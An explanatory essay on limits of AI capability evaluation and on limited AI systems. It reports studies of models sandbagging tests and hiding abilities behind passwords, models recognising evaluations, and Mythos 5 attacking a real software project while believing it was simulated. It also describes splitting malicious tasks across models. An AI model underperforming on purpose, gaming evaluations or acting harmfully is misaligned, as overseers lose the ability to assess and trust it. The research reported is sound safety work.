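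Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with that decision but complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that nobody outside the company knew what number would have crossed the threshold. He expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and he doubts that these tests would give advance notice. If he is right, a developer's models could pass every assessment by a small margin until one was far over the threshold.

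### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems and documents about what would happen afterwards. It got 99% right when the documents gave it a reason to do well, but 34% when it read that a high score would lead its developers to remove its skill at arithmetic.

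To find out whether testers can detect hidden abilities, researchers train models to hide an ability and then ask others to recover it. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) built models that showed an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Better prompting recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but on code-writing tasks, only further training recovered it from the models with the strongest password locks.

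The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a harder contest, which Taylor, Black and colleagues describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). A red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a blue team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Methods based only on the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods based on the models' internals seemed more promising but were not reliable either.

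Training did much better. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

That is a serious defect in a lie detector but a minor one for the inability argument, which does not depend on knowing why a model scored badly. A developer can train every model on a few good demonstrations, test it again and use the higher score. But this method requires someone who can supply correct demonstrations, and nobody can do that for the abilities that worry Yudkowsky most. It was also tested on models that people had trained to hide their skills, and a model that started hiding its skills on its own might respond differently.

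Sandbagging matters less for some kinds of harm than for others. If a model hides its knowledge of chemistry from users as well as testers, no user benefits from that knowledge until someone draws it out. Sandbagging matters more when a model hides its skill at evading supervision, because hiding the skill doesn't stop the model from using it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins its case about misaligned models by claiming that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Its list of limitations concedes that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

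### Models that recognise a test

To behave well only during tests, a model has to recognize when it is being tested, and recent models often consider that they might be. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The model considered that it might be in an evaluation, which it was, but the figure doesn't show that the model believed this. It also doesn't show that this suspicion made the model behave better. Because the figure comes from a test of conduct, it is not direct evidence of whether the model hid any skills.

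A model's suspicion that it is being tested reduces what good behaviour in the test can prove. In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. Suppose such a model shows no misconduct in 1,000 runs but was suspicious in 960 of them. Only the other 40 runs are evidence of its ordinary conduct. At 95% confidence, 40 clean runs are compatible with a misconduct rate of up to 7%. If the model had suspected nothing in all 1,000 runs, that limit would have been 0.3%.

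To know how close Mythos 5.2 is to the worst case, testers would have to measure how its behaviour changes with its suspicion that it is being tested. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, found almost nothing about this in the model's system card. Anthropic had examined the model's internal activity during its behavioural audits and judged that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. It did not estimate whether that awareness improved or worsened the model's conduct, or by how much. The sharp fall in sandbox violations between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 is therefore harder to interpret than it looks.

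A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. In the July incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, the model thought the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found in replays that it frequently reached this conclusion and gave invalid reasons for it. They found similar results in models from other companies. They advise against excusing bad conduct in a test on the grounds that the model knew nobody would get hurt, since a model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do the same thing to real people.

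Misconduct in tests is therefore much stronger evidence against a model than good conduct is in its favour. But the experts interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about how much even misconduct means in scenarios designed to tempt a model. Observing models in everyday use cannot fully make up for weaker tests, because frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor, according to the institute.

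### Gains after the test

Even if testers find the true upper limit of a model's capability, the model can still become more capable later without any change to its weights.

The simplest way is to spend more on each query. A model can think for longer, or it can try the same problem many times and keep the best result. If each try has a chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

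1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that writes a working exploit once in a hundred tries will probably fail a test that allows it five tries, but an attacker who lets it try 300 times has a 95% chance of getting a working exploit. Trying many times works when success is easy to recognise, as when an attacker can see whether an exploit has opened a locked computer. It works much less well in biology, where checking a single attempt might take weeks in a laboratory.

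Tools add ability in a different way. A chat model that makes mistakes in long calculations stops making them when someone connects it to a program that runs code. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British technology trade association techUK, relays the institute's finding that such supporting software remains a key factor in advancing frontier AI. AI agents that can search or run code are becoming more useful for designing biological materials and can automate parts of the work.

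Further training can restore knowledge that a developer has removed or teach a model new skills. An organisation relying on a safety assessment may not know that the model has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice. A hospital's assessment of its assistant in March might therefore not apply to the assistant it uses in April.

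Users can also combine systems. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed how an attacker can split up a malicious task. The attacker gives the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a capable model with good safeguards, and the easy but obviously malicious parts to a weak model without safeguards. Together the two models produced harmful results, such as code with security holes, much more often than either did alone, so testing each model by itself would not reveal this risk.

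A company that keeps the weights private can limit most of these gains, though it cannot see what a customer does with the answers elsewhere. The same test result therefore justifies more confidence in a private model than in a published one.

High prices can also keep most people from using a dangerous ability, but only for a while, because the cost of reaching a given benchmark score keeps falling. If it fell 13-fold a year, a query that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. On some benchmarks, prices have fallen by a factor of hundreds in a year.

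The supposed rate applies to the cheapest way to reach a score, which may involve a newer model, so it does not mean that any particular model becomes 13 times cheaper to run. But cheaper queries also allow more tries for the same money, which can raise the chance of success even if the model gets no better at the task. If one try at an exploit costs $1,000 and succeeds 1% of the time, and tries became 13 times cheaper each year, $1,000 would buy 13 tries and a 12% chance of success after one year, and 169 tries and an 82% chance after two.

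### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Because abilities are hard to measure, some lawmakers have instead used training compute, the amount of computing that goes into training a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply their main duties to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer knows a model's training compute before the model exists, the model cannot change it by deliberately underperforming on tests, and inspectors can check it roughly by counting chips.

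Training compute is a poor proxy for capability because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He credits rapid progress in algorithms, which he says has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

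Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's co-founders, said the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵.

Lowering the computing limit helps only for a time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ after about two years at the slow end of that range, and after less than seven months at the fast end. Because the range is so wide, regulators would also not know how quickly to lower the limit.

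Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments as well as the final training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many algorithmic improvements work well only at large scale. In his invented example, a new design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small training run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Someone with a few hidden chips would then gain much less from a published discovery than a leading company would.

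In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before any training by reward. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered it a much better guide than compute alone because it reflects gains in efficiency. Kaplan agrees that it is useful for research and as an early warning, but thinks it should not be the basis for a limit because it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining.

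Older OpenAI models show how much that can be. The table uses figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. The last column is Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. The relation between loss and capability also changes over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that measures of capability did not speed up to match.

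Kaplan also objects that a developer could make its pretraining loss look worse and lose almost no sales, because customers do not pay for low loss. To make a finished product look weak, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie. He adds that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to rely more on training by reward, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of automated training tasks, and a mistake in how one of them assigns rewards can teach a model to pursue the score itself.

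He supports this with results from four Claude models that went through the same later stages of training. In automated audits, misalignment scores improved steadily with size, from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If that pattern is real, a capability limit could permit the systems that behave worse. But Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure regulators adopt.

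No single number on this list measures what a query can do. Compute doesn't account for better algorithms, pretraining loss doesn't account for later training, and neither accounts for the tools and extra thinking time that a user adds. They also don't show which capabilities a model has. A company could use 10²⁵ operations to train a model on protein sequences or on ordinary text, and the two models would be dangerous in different ways.

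### Why tools tend to become agents

Even if everyone could measure a capability limit, people would still have reasons to exceed it. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) is the best-known argument that such a limit would not hold. He uses "tool" much as Karnofsky did, to mean a system that advises people and leaves the actions to them.

Part of his argument is economic. A program that recommends trades and waits for a person to approve them will lose money to one that trades by itself. The same is true wherever speed matters or human attention is expensive, so firms that keep their AI as a tool will lose business to those that don't.

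Branwen also argued that agents give better answers. An agent can choose which document to read, how long to think about a hard step, when to run a program and what new data to collect, and each of these choices improves its conclusions. A chat model that searches the web before it replies is a small example. This half of the argument is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to build a pure question-answerer, because it applies even to customers who want only answers.

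His prediction has largely come true, since the leading developers now train their general models to work as agents. But people often use laws to resist the kind of pressure he describes. A drug company would make money sooner if it could skip clinical trials, but the trials survive because its competitors can't skip them either. Similarly, if the law required every AI developer to keep a person in charge of certain actions, developers would not lose customers to competitors by doing so.

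Companies are trying some of this voluntarily. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access much like an employee's. Kaplan wants them to test models before release, and with good reason. In November Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best it had released, so a limit that applied only to products would have missed the stronger model.

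Barnett describes what a binding international version might require. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory and restrict research that makes training more efficient. People could keep using existing models. Governments could also permit training on narrow, safe subjects if inspectors could confirm what the chips were doing.

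Such a treaty is more feasible because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Verification would still be difficult. In a June 2026 essay, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic wrote that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that a country that cheated while others paused might take the lead. They still favour having the option of a pause, according to 龙 in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*.

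Kaplan's figures make the treaty harder to design. backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that if frontier models need so little compute, unmonitored chips might soon be enough to train a dangerous one. Another LessWrong user replied that Anthropic's statement covered most of its 2026 models but not necessarily the strongest, which may have used more compute.

An alternative is to limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable, whatever the size of each training run. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which work would count toward the limit. They would rather include some harmless work than let companies relabel capability research as something else. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but it would leave no exempt computing power for safety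 research.

Whichever rule governments chose, they would have to stop a dangerous model before anyone trained it. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a few, and no country could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Governments could not test a model that did not yet exist, so they would have to rely on compute or some other forecast of ability, and set the limit low enough to allow for errors in the forecast.

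## What limited systems can do, for good and for harm

Such a low limit would also rule out some useful systems. How much people would lose depends on whether a system can be capable enough to do important work but too limited to cause a catastrophe. Ngo and Yudkowsky debated this for mathematics and alignment research, and AI has since produced notable results in both. Biology and chemistry raise a separate problem, because a program with no aims can still help a malicious user do great harm.

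### An oracle that only proves theorems

Mathematics looked like the safest case. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's 2021 conversation, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that it ruled out very little, but he did not know how to build such an AI safely. He thought building one would become the obvious line of research if it could perform a pivotal act just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people.

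Yudkowsky and alexei, in *Relevant limited AI*, describe a very tightly restricted version, which they call a Provability Oracle:

1. Someone gives the oracle a mathematical statement in a formal language.
2. The oracle, which sits in a shielded box, may output a proof of the statement and nothing else.
3. A simple program checks the proof inside a sandbox. The oracle does not know the program's exact code.
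4. The program outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not, then deletes the proof.

The oracle cannot persuade anyone with a message hidden in the proof, because nobody reads the proof. It would also struggle to exploit a bug in a checker it has never seen. If the checker is sound, a 1 means the theorem is provable, whatever the oracle's aims. A 0 is less informative, since the oracle may have missed a proof that exists.

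Yudkowsky and alexei accept that people might be able to foresee everything such a system could do, but doubt that it would be useful enough. They write that nobody has described a plan that would save the world if only people could tell which theorems were provable. They list finding a limited AI that is useful enough as an open problem, and suggest features that might help, such as a goal that people can specify exactly and a range of options so small that it contains no surprises. A theorem-prover has both features, but there is still no known theorem worth proving for this purpose.

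Some people propose that the world agree to build only theorem-provers. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that the safety would then come from the agreement. Nobody can ask a theorem-prover to prove that it is safe to use, because nobody knows how to state that claim mathematically. According to the supplement, people who could state it would understand intelligence so well that they could probably design a safe AI without the proof.

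That last step is doubtful, because it is often much easier to state a property than to build something that has it. The rule that a program must never reveal a password is easy to write down, but large programs often break it. Now that AI systems can find security flaws by themselves, an oracle that could prove that banking or hospital software follows such rules would be very valuable, though it would still not amount to a pivotal act.

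Yudkowsky imagined aliens promising to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers. In that case, he said, building a shallow, pattern-memorising AI mathematician would be a plausible way to save the world.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics and explains that the zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

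Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

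Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a further check of all 175,187 files at the University of Waterloo. It included a second, independently written checker, which found no errors in nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems. Rubinstein ran the check with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so one Claude system helped to check another's work. This is a limited concern because the checking programs produced the result, and other people got the same result with different tools.

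The third step of the oracle scheme therefore works in practice, even at an enormous scale, and mathematicians can accept Claude's theorem without trusting Claude. But Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that these checks do not explain the proof. A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge said he had released the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

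### What kind of system found it

Alpöge's announcement does not name the version of Claude, but *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes it as one of Anthropic's unreleased models. Claude models are general models that write software, hold conversations and prove theorems, and there is no sign that Anthropic built a separate system for mathematics.

Earlier results support the same conclusion. In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. In August Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude, running in Claude Code, had found a new lower bound connected with the zeta function. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had told it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis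 itself. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself.

Alpöge did much more to direct the work on the full proof. The main steps took from early October to mid-November. He had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and he led Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then went ahead of him, using parts of number theory that he said he knew little about.

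Very little of this resembled the Provability Oracle:

| | Provability Oracle | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Could cover mathematics alone | Covers most subjects, including computers and people |
| Contact with people | None, apart from one digit | Weeks of conversation with a mathematician |
| Checker | A program it has never seen | Public software that it knows well |
| What people receive | 1 or 0 | 17 million lines of code |

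The last row matters because a Lean file can run other programs while a computer compiles it, so dozens of people who compiled the library were trusting that it contained no code that would attack their machines. The checkers that read only the exported proof do not carry this risk. Nothing bad happened, but people could have been much more careful.

Ngo had expected that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without acquiring goals about the outside world. The proof supports part of this, because a system produced superhuman mathematics without any known disaster, so the ability to prove very hard theorems is not enough to cause one. But the proof provides little evidence about whether the system has goals. It also doesn't test a system that knows only mathematics, because nobody has shown that such a system could have found the proof, or what else it would have learned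 in doing so.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI agent that turned the solar system into computing equipment because it was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis. People have now made that request, and the AI used only the computers it was given. The request is therefore not dangerous in itself. This does not refute Bostrom, because the danger in his example comes from the agent's power and aims. His agent was a superintelligence that cared only about the answer.

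### Reactions to the proof

Yudkowsky did not find the outcome reassuring. In a post included in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called the hypothesis the result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Nobody can make a bomb from uranium at that level, but the same equipment can enrich it further. In his view, the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI.

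Häggström, himself a mathematician, likewise thinks that mathematical skill has much in common with skill at AI research. Williams suggests that mathematical skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. An AI system could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Williams and Yudkowsky could both be right. A developer can automatically score millions of attempts at a proof or a faster training method and use the scores as rewards, but can't do this for everyday tasks such as planning a wedding. If automatic scoring determines which skills improve, AI will remain uneven for some time, but AI research will be among the fields where it improves fastest. In that case, a mathematical AI's weakness at everyday tasks might not keep it safe.

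On 7 December, Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working closely with Claude, had proved the abc conjecture and many other famous statements in number theory, according to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026). Yudkowsky's example required a shallow AI that knew only mathematics, but Claude is a general model. The proof also does not help anyone control the next model.

### What a proof checker leaves out

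A checker can establish that a theorem is true, but not what people will do with it, as two results from 2026 make clear.

The first concerns 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. The task is to determine whether n statements, each either true or false, can be assigned values that satisfy every condition on a given list. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each extra statement doubles the work. Much faster methods exist, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the number of steps must always grow at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c greater than zero. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on this assumption.

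The exponential time hypothesis is false. In October, OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found, with a machine-checked proof in Lean. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) describes it in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (October 2026) published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and an internal Claude model had found the core of it with no human input.

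These proofs contain a method that people can use. A search for someone's secret key can be rewritten as a 3-SAT puzzle, so a fast enough method would break the ciphers that protect bank accounts and private messages. Whether this method is fast enough depends on details that the theorem leaves open. As an invented example, suppose it took 2^√n steps to solve a puzzle with n statements, and a cipher with a 128-bit key became a puzzle with 10,000 statements. The method would then take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, whereas trying every key would take 2¹²⁸. That is about 270 million times faster, but still far beyond any computer. A better version might be fast enough to run, and the checker would approve both versions without warning about the second.

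The other case had an immediate practical effect. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. This took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

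Halving a key's strength in bits cuts an attacker's work by far more than half. If a scheme has 128-bit strength, someone who can test a trillion possibilities a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. At 64 bits, the same person would need seven months.

The discovery did good because Anthropic published it and nobody yet relied on HAWK. If banks and governments had already adopted the scheme, a criminal who got the same correct answer from the same model could have used it to forge signatures.

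Limiting the oracle's output to a single digit does not remove this problem either. Some widely used keys depend on a large number N that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who learns the primes can break the key. A user could repeatedly ask the oracle whether N has a prime factor below some number M, halving the range that might contain the smaller prime each time. If N has 1,024 binary digits, the smaller prime has at most 512, so a user could find it with about 512 harmless-looking questions if the oracle were able to find the proofs.

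The oracle's restrictions protect people from the oracle quite well, but they do little to stop people from using it to harm one another. The oracle's owners would also have to decide who may ask questions, and which ones.

### AI that does alignment research

An oracle that only produces proofs would be fairly safe but would not solve the alignment problem. Ngo hoped that AI could make progress on alignment itself before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky saw almost no overlap between that task and proving the abc conjecture without thinking too deeply. He expected the first workable approach to alignment to consist almost entirely of keeping an AI from thinking about dangerous subjects. But an AI that works on alignment has to think about several such subjects, including how other AI systems work.

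Experiments have since shown that AI can do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. They reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

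This is real help, and it came from systems that people were already using. But each failure came with a test, so the agents could try an idea, check the score and try again, which made the work more like mathematics than it sounds. A better score is weaker evidence than a proof, though, because training on a test can leave the wider fault in place, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Small models may also lack the faults that matter most in large ones.

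Much of alignment research has no objective score, so someone has to judge which problem to work on and whether a proposal would still work on a more capable system that nobody has built. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) tested this kind of judgement by showing AI models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human.

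The best model's score of 60% amounts to about 55 of the 92 pairs, while guessing would get 46 right on average. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the model may have done hardly better than chance. The experts' labels are imperfect too, since a human matched them only 77% of the time. Sarah Wang (November 2026) repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. The newer models were much more capable in general, but this does not seem to have improved their judgement of research.

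Small differences in judgement compound over a series of research choices. Suppose a good idea has to beat a worse one in each of three rounds before anyone tests it. A judge who is right 77% of the time lets the good idea through all three rounds 46% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time does so only 22% of the time. AI agents can produce ideas much faster than people can. If they cannot also tell which ideas are good, people will have to do most of the choosing or wait for experimental results.

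### Whether help comes before danger

Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, argues that the proof should make people more hopeful. Snider thinks Claude is a counterexample to the usual objection to automating safety research, which is that any AI clever enough to do it would be too dangerous to trust. Claude became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world, and people can leave it working on their computers for weeks. An AI that can get through 175,187 files of number theory might also be able to work out what billions of features inside a neural network do.

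Snider adds that Claude could easily have held back by telling Alpöge that the problem was beyond it. Alpöge would probably have believed this and moved on to something easier. Claude could also have broken into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution. As far as anyone knows, it did neither.

This is reasonable evidence of good conduct in one project, though we can't tell from a success how often a model holds back. If Claude had quietly given up on some other problem, nobody would have written an article about it. Other projects went worse. In July, only four months earlier, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, also during a long technical task. One of Snider's readers asked how research differs from acting independently in the real world, when only a robot seems to be missing. An AI that runs experiments for weeks, writes its own programs and manages sixty copies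 of itself already has considerable independence.

Another reader argued that everything depends on how hard alignment is. If it is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, the AI's proof is excellent news. If it is much harder, or if no lasting solution exists, the same AI will help little with alignment but will be an excellent assistant for building more powerful AI. Häggström quotes a similar point from Nate Soares, who was replying to people who had suggested that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought. Soares said that finding much more efficient AI algorithms might then be easier than expected too.

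The results on research judgement strengthen this objection. AI is improving fastest at work that can be measured with a number, such as a benchmark score or the cost of a training run. Research that makes AI more capable usually produces such numbers, while alignment research has fewer of them. The same AI could therefore speed up both kinds of research and still leave alignment further behind, unless developers give alignment a larger share of the work.

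The order of events also differs between fields. AI was already dangerous in cybersecurity when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published their results in August. So AI became useful for alignment when it could already do serious harm, and developers were limiting the danger by monitoring use, restricting access and training models to behave well.

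That weakens the inability argument but not Ngo's wider position. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* maintains that an AI able to do alignment research would be too capable to be passively safe, and for the leading general models this now looks right. The supplement adds that such an AI would already have to be aligned, which would defeat the purpose of using it for that research. This doesn't follow when people can check the AI's work without trusting it. They can check a proof, for example, or test whether a new training method lowers the rate of deception in a small model. The argument is much more convincing for the parts of alignment research that nobody knows how to check.

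### Scientific tools that have no aims

Worries about AI in mathematics and alignment research are mostly about what the AI might do. A program that predicts how a molecule behaves has no plans and never disobeys. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that such a program can still contribute to a disaster, because a malicious expert who wants a new biological weapon needs only a model with strong biological skills. The article compares a narrow AI to a gun in the hands of a toddler. It predicts, without offering data, that the first large-scale harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in all others.

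A 2022 experiment shows how the misuse could begin. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a program that a small drug company used to suggest new medicines. The program normally gave molecules a lower score if they were likely to be poisonous. For a conference on threats from new technology, the researchers made it prefer poisonous molecules instead. Within hours it had suggested tens of thousands, including some known chemical weapons, though the researchers did not make any of them.

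This is a small example of Yudkowsky's argument about search, since changing the score was enough to give the program the opposite task. The program had no tendency to cause or avoid harm, which also illustrates why a narrow system's disposition offers no protection.

The experiment did not show that the company could have produced a weapon. Listing molecules is only one stage of making one, and the scores were only predictions. Somebody would still have had to find out which molecules were poisonous, obtain the ingredients, and make and handle the product without being caught or killed. The list would be most useful to a group that already had chemists and a laboratory.

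Narrow tools are also harder to protect against misuse than chat models in one respect. A chat model receives requests in ordinary language, so it can detect that a user wants to hurt people, and refuse. A protein predictor receives a string of letters that stand for amino acids, which does not include the user's reasons, and the program has no ability to process such information.

Few developers of these tools have tried to find a substitute. According to the 2026 international report by Bengio and colleagues, only about 3% of the 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards. Someone blocked by a general model's filters may therefore be able to download an unprotected specialised model for free.

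Limiting what a narrow model learns is one safeguard that suits it. Evo 2, a 2025 model from the Arc Institute in California, predicts and writes DNA sequences. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data, so it did poorly on those viruses. But they also published the weights, and Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* that further training could restore some of the missing ability, as it can in general models.

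Another safeguard applies later, when someone orders DNA from a company that makes it. Many of these companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, found that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences no longer looked like the ones on the list, and some screening programs missed many of them. Once updated, the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Screening works regardless of which AI model the customer used and whether that model had safeguards. It does not cover companies that don't screen their orders or laboratories that can make their own DNA.

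Biology seems to contain systems that are both valuable and limited enough to use. AlphaFold is one, since knowing a protein's shape is far from having a weapon, and the survey figure that Fattahi relayed implies that most of the best tools have no clear potential for misuse. They differ from the dangerous ones more in what they do than in how well they do it. A very accurate model of how proteins fold may be safer to offer to everyone than a mediocre one that suggests changes to a virus.
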